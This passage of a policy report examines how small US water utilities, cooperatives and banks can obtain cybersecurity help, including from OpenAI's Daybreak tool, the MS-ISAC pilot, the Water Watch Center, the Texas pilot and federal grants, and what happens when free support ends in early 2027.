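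Because real attacks are rare, even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model checks 1,000 logins a month, one of them an intruder's, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if it catches the intruder, the operator gets about 11 alerts, ten of them false. The agencies advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events before relying on a system. In a plant, false alarms can distract staff or lead to an unnecessary shutdown.

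The agencies' advice on data is the hardest to reconcile with Daybreak. They list network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic among the records operators should protect most carefully, because these stay useful to attackers for years. They also advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside companies. But OpenAI's first two steps depend on this kind of information, and its models run on computers the utility doesn't control.

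A utility can reduce the risk by sending less information. To check for new warnings, an AI tool needs only the make, model and software version of each device, without the name of the town or site. To review firewall rules, it needs to know which addresses can connect to which, but the utility can replace the real addresses with consistent substitutes. The utility should always remove passwords. Someone still has to prepare the files properly, and the contract should specify how long OpenAI keeps them and who can see them.

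The agencies also advise operators to consider whether an established, simpler technology would meet their needs before turning to AI. For a town with six PLCs, an accurate spreadsheet and a regular external scan might be enough. AI has more to offer a cooperative with dozens of substations, or a contractor who looks after 50 towns, because checking all the settings and warnings by hand would take too long.

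### Results from small operators

No small water utility, power provider or community bank is known to have published measured results from Daybreak or a similar tool, and OpenAI's account of the help it gave after the July attacks includes none. OpenAI's playbook includes Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and used agents on 128 code repositories, and the financial technology company Ramp, which fixed about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the patches. Both companies are very different from small operators because they write their own software and employ engineers who can change it.

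The playbook suggests measuring the quality of findings, how long they take to reach the right person, the number of verified repairs, and the money and staff time spent. A small operator could publish these figures without naming itself or describing its weaknesses. It would also be useful to report how many serious findings were still open after 90 days and whether any repair had interrupted service. For the utility in the invented example, a report that counted only findings would show 200 and omit that eight repairs had been made after a month.

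## How the help reaches small operators

A utility with nobody to run Daybreak needs someone else to do at least part of the work. OpenAI wrote in its September announcement that access to models is useful only if defenders also have training and support. The company offers a pilot with MS-ISAC, meetings with utilities and products from partner companies. Other organizations provide free monitoring, tools or advice, mostly to water utilities.

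| Route | What the operator gets | Who does the work | Who pays | Known reach | When the money ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-ISAC pilot | Daybreak, training and hands-on help | The operator's staff, with guidance | OpenAI, at least for Daybreak | Not disclosed | No announced plan |
| OpenAI's partner products | Security products and services that use Daybreak models | The operator's staff or the partner | Probably the customer | Not disclosed | The customer pays or cancels |
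| Water Watch Center | Round-the-clock monitoring and advice | Private security firms | DEF CON Franklin | About 100 inquiries | Monitoring stops unless someone else pays |
| Texas pilot | Free security and AI tools | 13 companies, with the utilities | Not the utilities | Not disclosed | Possible expansion to other states |
| State and local grants in Tennessee | Monitoring, training and equipment | Contractors and local staff | Mainly the federal government | 89,684 devices | Subscriptions lapse |
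| Traveling advisers | Visits from a specialist | The specialist | The federal government | None, still a proposal | Visits stop |

### OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC

MS-ISAC warns thousands of public bodies about threats and helps them respond to attacks. In the pilot, OpenAI gives an initial group of public-sector and water system defenders access to Daybreak, along with guided training and hands-on help. They learn to check findings, decide which matter most and arrange repairs. Public hospitals also belong to MS-ISAC, so the pilot could eventually help some of them, even though OpenAI left hospitals off its list of priorities.

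The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2026), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, says participants in the pilot will differ in size, region and security experience. CIS and OpenAI also promise guidance and lessons for organizations outside the pilot. The mix of participants is sensible, but a town with one water operator will find the lessons useful only if CIS reports the results for small participants separately. A state agency with its own security team could do well with Daybreak for reasons that don't apply to the town.

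The pilot lasts six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If it started when OpenAI announced it, it will end in early March 2027, when OpenAI also wants recipients to have used up the $1 billion. Guidance published at the end of the pilot would come too late for most recipients.

Help Net Security noted in September that OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the initial group. Neither OpenAI nor CIS is known to have published any results by early December. By contrast, OpenAI has given a monthly usage figure for NATO.

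MS-ISAC serves public bodies, so city-owned utilities can join but private banks and electric cooperatives normally cannot. CIS describes the pilot as open to "critical infrastructure organizations" as well as governments, so a few others may be eligible.

### MS-ISAC's lost federal funding

MS-ISAC is taking on this work with less federal support than before. CISA ended its funding agreement with CIS in 2025 and turned to grants, free tools and direct assistance, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026).

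State officials raised the cuts at a congressional hearing in May 2026. Tennessee's chief information officer asked for help with gaps left by reductions in MS-ISAC's services (Darby, 2026). Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, listed the canceled funding among several federal protections that were "being dismantled" and warned that the state and local grant program was about to expire. In September, CISA ended six of its free assessments, so parts of the help meant to replace MS-ISAC's funding had also become less certain.

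MS-ISAC now charges for membership. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) report *State and Local Cybersecurity Spending in 2026* (2026) says that some states use CIS membership options to protect their smallest communities. CIS sees "several positive impacts" in the new model, but it is not a neutral judge because the memberships are its own.

When a state buys MS-ISAC membership statewide, a small utility pays nothing and has no contract to negotiate. In other states, the utility has to find the fee, and someone has to persuade its board that threat warnings are worth it. The members with the least money are probably the most likely to leave, and they could miss out if OpenAI later expands the pilot through MS-ISAC's membership, as it hopes to.

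Membership also does little good if nobody reads the warnings. Tyler Scarlotta, who manages member programs at CIS, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have one IT or security employee, who is busy with daily tasks. In a 2024 survey of local governments, 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees.

### Meetings with utilities from 40 states

OpenAI also holds meetings where utilities, local governments and community banks can learn to use its tools. The second meeting for utilities, held in the week of the pledge, drew participants from 40 states who together serve more than half the US population.

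Large companies must account for much of that figure. One company that supplies 10 million people adds as much to the total as about 200 average cooperatives. The number of states is also a poor measure of attendance, because one company can operate in several.

Large utilities can still help smaller ones indirectly. Their engineers can tell OpenAI which tools work near plant equipment, and a wholesale supplier such as Dairyland could pass on what it learns to the local cooperatives it serves. But a town's only water operator can't easily leave the plant to attend a meeting.

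### Partner products

On the day of the pledge, OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak's models. OpenAI wrote that these would put the models in "the hands of the enterprise", a word that usually means large organizations. A product that sorts alerts from a company's existing security software is of little use to a utility without such software.

The services that partners run themselves could suit small operators better. If a community bank already pays an outside firm to monitor its computers and that firm starts using Daybreak, the bank benefits without applying for credits or training anyone. This may be the most realistic route for small banks, since the Water Watch Center and the Texas pilot serve only water systems.

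OpenAI does not separate the services from the products in its announcement or say whether operators can pay for either with their credits. If they can't, a small bank or utility would probably have to pay the partner's normal price.

### The Water Watch Center

The National Rural Water Association (NRWA) and DEF CON Franklin, a project of the DEF CON hacker conference, launched the Water Watch Center on 7 August, less than two weeks after the attacks in Minnesota. It offers managed services to utilities that have no security staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026).

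In a typical service of this kind, a security firm installs software that records logins, new programs and network connections. The firm's analysts examine anything suspicious, day or night. If a computer is infected, they may be able to isolate it themselves; otherwise, they call the utility. The operator can concentrate on treating water unless something seems wrong.

Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that DEF CON Franklin pays five firms to do this, and that the firms share what they learn about attacks through the NRWA-run center. The service is free for utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, according to Water Online's *Hunting Viruses In Your Water System*, so most of the country's community systems are eligible.

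The project had relied on volunteers, who set up password managers, listed equipment and assessed networks at five utilities in four states, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. Jeff Moss, DEF CON's founder, said in HSToday's *Water Watch Center Launched to Defend Utilities Against Foreign Hacks* that the volunteers had spent two years testing ideas, "many of which didn't work." Paying firms is a reasonable next step, because volunteers with other jobs cannot watch hundreds of networks overnight.

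By late November, nearly 100 utilities in 26 states had contacted the center, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026). Teale's *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (2026) puts the number at more than 100. Either figure is about 0.2% of the eligible systems.

The number of utilities receiving the service is probably lower. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes monitoring and assistance as already under way in all 26 states. But Industrial Cyber Brief reports only that the first systems are being monitored around the clock, so many of the others may still be waiting.

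Monitoring might not have caught the July intruders, because they reached many PLCs directly through cellular modems, and software on an office PC would not detect that connection. The center also pays for consultations, and a consultant who asked how the operator starts a pump from home might find the modem right away.

It is unclear how long DEF CON Franklin can keep paying the firms. If the money runs out, the monitoring will stop, but a utility that has taken its PLCs off the internet will still be safer than before.

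### The Texas pilot

Project Watershed 250 gives water utilities in Texas free security and AI tools. The federal government launched it with the state on 31 August, three days before OpenAI's pledge, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, oversees the work, with the EPA and CISA as federal partners.

Thirteen companies provide services, including Microsoft, Google, Dragos and the firewall makers Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, but not OpenAI. This range helps because a utility with an exposed PLC may need a firewall or an industrial engineer more than an AI model. But a small utility that receives tools from several companies also gets several sets of alerts. Someone at Texas Cyber Command or one of the companies would have to choose a few tools, then install and explain them.

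The White House had reportedly been working on the pilot for months before the July attacks. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said its lessons would guide any expansion to other states and rural communities. The pilot runs for six months, until about the end of February 2027. There is no known public count of the utilities taking part.

Kramer and colleagues call the effort well intentioned but argue that it does not address the underlying causes of weak security, including the EPA's limited powers and small utilities' lack of money and staff. They are right that six months of free tools cannot solve those problems. The pilot could still be worthwhile if participants use it to close connections that intruders might otherwise exploit for years.

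### Tennessee's use of federal grants

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program gives federal money to states, mainly for their local governments. Tennessee received about $21 million over four rounds and kept 5% for administration. The state focused on services that require little work from local staff, according to Darby.

The money helped protect 89,684 computers and other devices and train 21,236 employees. It also paid for firewalls, recovery systems and outside IT management for places with no IT staff. Even if the whole $21 million had gone to protecting devices, the federal cost would have been about $234 per device over the four rounds.

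More than 200 organizations completed a national security review three years in a row, and their average score rose by 19.2%. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the grants worked, because the organizations assessed themselves and those that stayed for three years were probably more committed than the rest. Public works bodies improved by more than 28%, though Darby does not say how many of them run water systems.

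A state that buys services for many places at once can spare rural utilities much of the trouble with this program that Nicole Tisdale described to Congress. Tennessee still required local bodies to complete the review to become eligible, but one small town with no IT staff called that "attainable."

Darby warned that without further federal money, local governments would lose their device monitoring, which depends on paid subscriptions, and many could not keep their outside IT managers. A firewall would last longer but would need updates. Cooperatives have their own federal program, but its payments have been slow.

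### Traveling advisers and coaches

The proposed Cybersecurity for Rural Water Systems Act would send specialists from one small utility to the next. Each specialist would cover about 490 systems, by the earlier estimate. At one system a day, 230 working days a year, a specialist would need more than two years to visit them all once.

A single day may be enough for an adviser to find a modem, change a factory password and make sure the operator can still start the pump. An adviser can't monitor a network through one-day visits, but could make repairs that a remote monitoring firm had recommended and nobody at the utility knew how to carry out.

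An earlier pilot for small and medium-sized water utilities provides some evidence for giving utilities personal help. The Cyber Readiness Institute and its partners tested whether simple training in safer habits could measurably improve utilities' readiness. The institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* describes a free coach who guided each utility through the program, which initially aimed to reach 50 utilities.

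The full pilot lasted two years and involved 200 utilities, according to CSO Online's *Water utilities strengthen cybersecurity through cooperation* (2026). A main finding was that training has to come with adequate support. Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) makes the same case. Microsoft sponsored the pilot and sells security products, and the coaches taught good habits, not how to use AI. Still, if utilities needed a coach for basic training, they will probably need one for Daybreak.

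### Shared services or separate tools

The main advantage of a shared service is that small utilities can split the cost of analysts none of them could afford alone. A utility given its own tool would still have no one to read the alerts.

A shared team can also notice patterns across its customers. If an intruder changes a PLC's address in one town on Sunday night, the team can check its other customers before Monday morning. An operator who sees only one system might mistake the problem for a broken sensor and spend those hours looking for it.

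An outside analyst knows less about the plant than its operator does. A login at two in the morning could come from an intruder or from a contractor fixing a pump, and the analyst may have to wake the operator to find out. Cutting off the contractor by mistake could stop the repair.

When operators share a provider, its mistakes also affect them, as happened to Marquis' clients. A small operator therefore still needs to know what its provider has promised and ask for proof that the work is done.

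If an operator had its own AI tool, a manager could use it to read the provider's monthly report and list unanswered questions. The operator would also keep more control over its equipment records, which it would otherwise have to share with the provider. But both benefits require an employee with some time and technical confidence.

For an operator without such a person, a shared service should come first. OpenAI could support this by giving credits to organizations that help many utilities, such as a state, NRWA or a cooperative's wholesale supplier. But credits would cover only the AI work, so these organizations would still need money for analysts and visits.

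### When the free period ends

Three sources of help could run out within about two weeks of each other in early 2027. The Texas pilot is due to finish around the end of February, and OpenAI wants its credits used up by early March. The MS-ISAC pilot would end at about the same time if it began in September. A small Texas utility that relied on all three could lose most of its outside help before it could budget for a replacement.

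What an operator pays OpenAI afterwards depends partly on who owns it. Suppose a utility with 1,000 connections has been using $2,000 in credits a month. If it is a verified government body, it could continue with Daybreak Blue for $1,000 a month, or $12 per connection a year, under the half-price agreement that OpenAI announced on 10 September. If it is a customer-owned cooperative, it would pay the standard price, or $24 per connection a year. The agreement has no minimum commitment, so a city utility could use less or leave. The discount ends in December 2028.

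Relying on one supplier carries risks beyond price. After six months, a utility might have organized its equipment list, past findings and weekly checks around Daybreak, and its one trained employee might know no other tool. OpenAI also decides who qualifies for access and can change its models or terms. The utility could limit this dependence by keeping its equipment list and repair records in ordinary files that a person or another company's model could read.

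A shared service would protect the utility from some of this, because the provider could switch to another AI model without retraining the utility's staff. But the utility would depend on the provider instead. The Water Watch Center's use of five firms may make it easier to replace one that fails, if the work is still funded.

Fixes such as closing a connection or deleting an account last without a subscription, while monitoring helps only as long as it continues. A small operator that expects to lose its credits in March would do well to spend them first on finding and fixing weaknesses, and to put off any daily routine it could not afford to continue.
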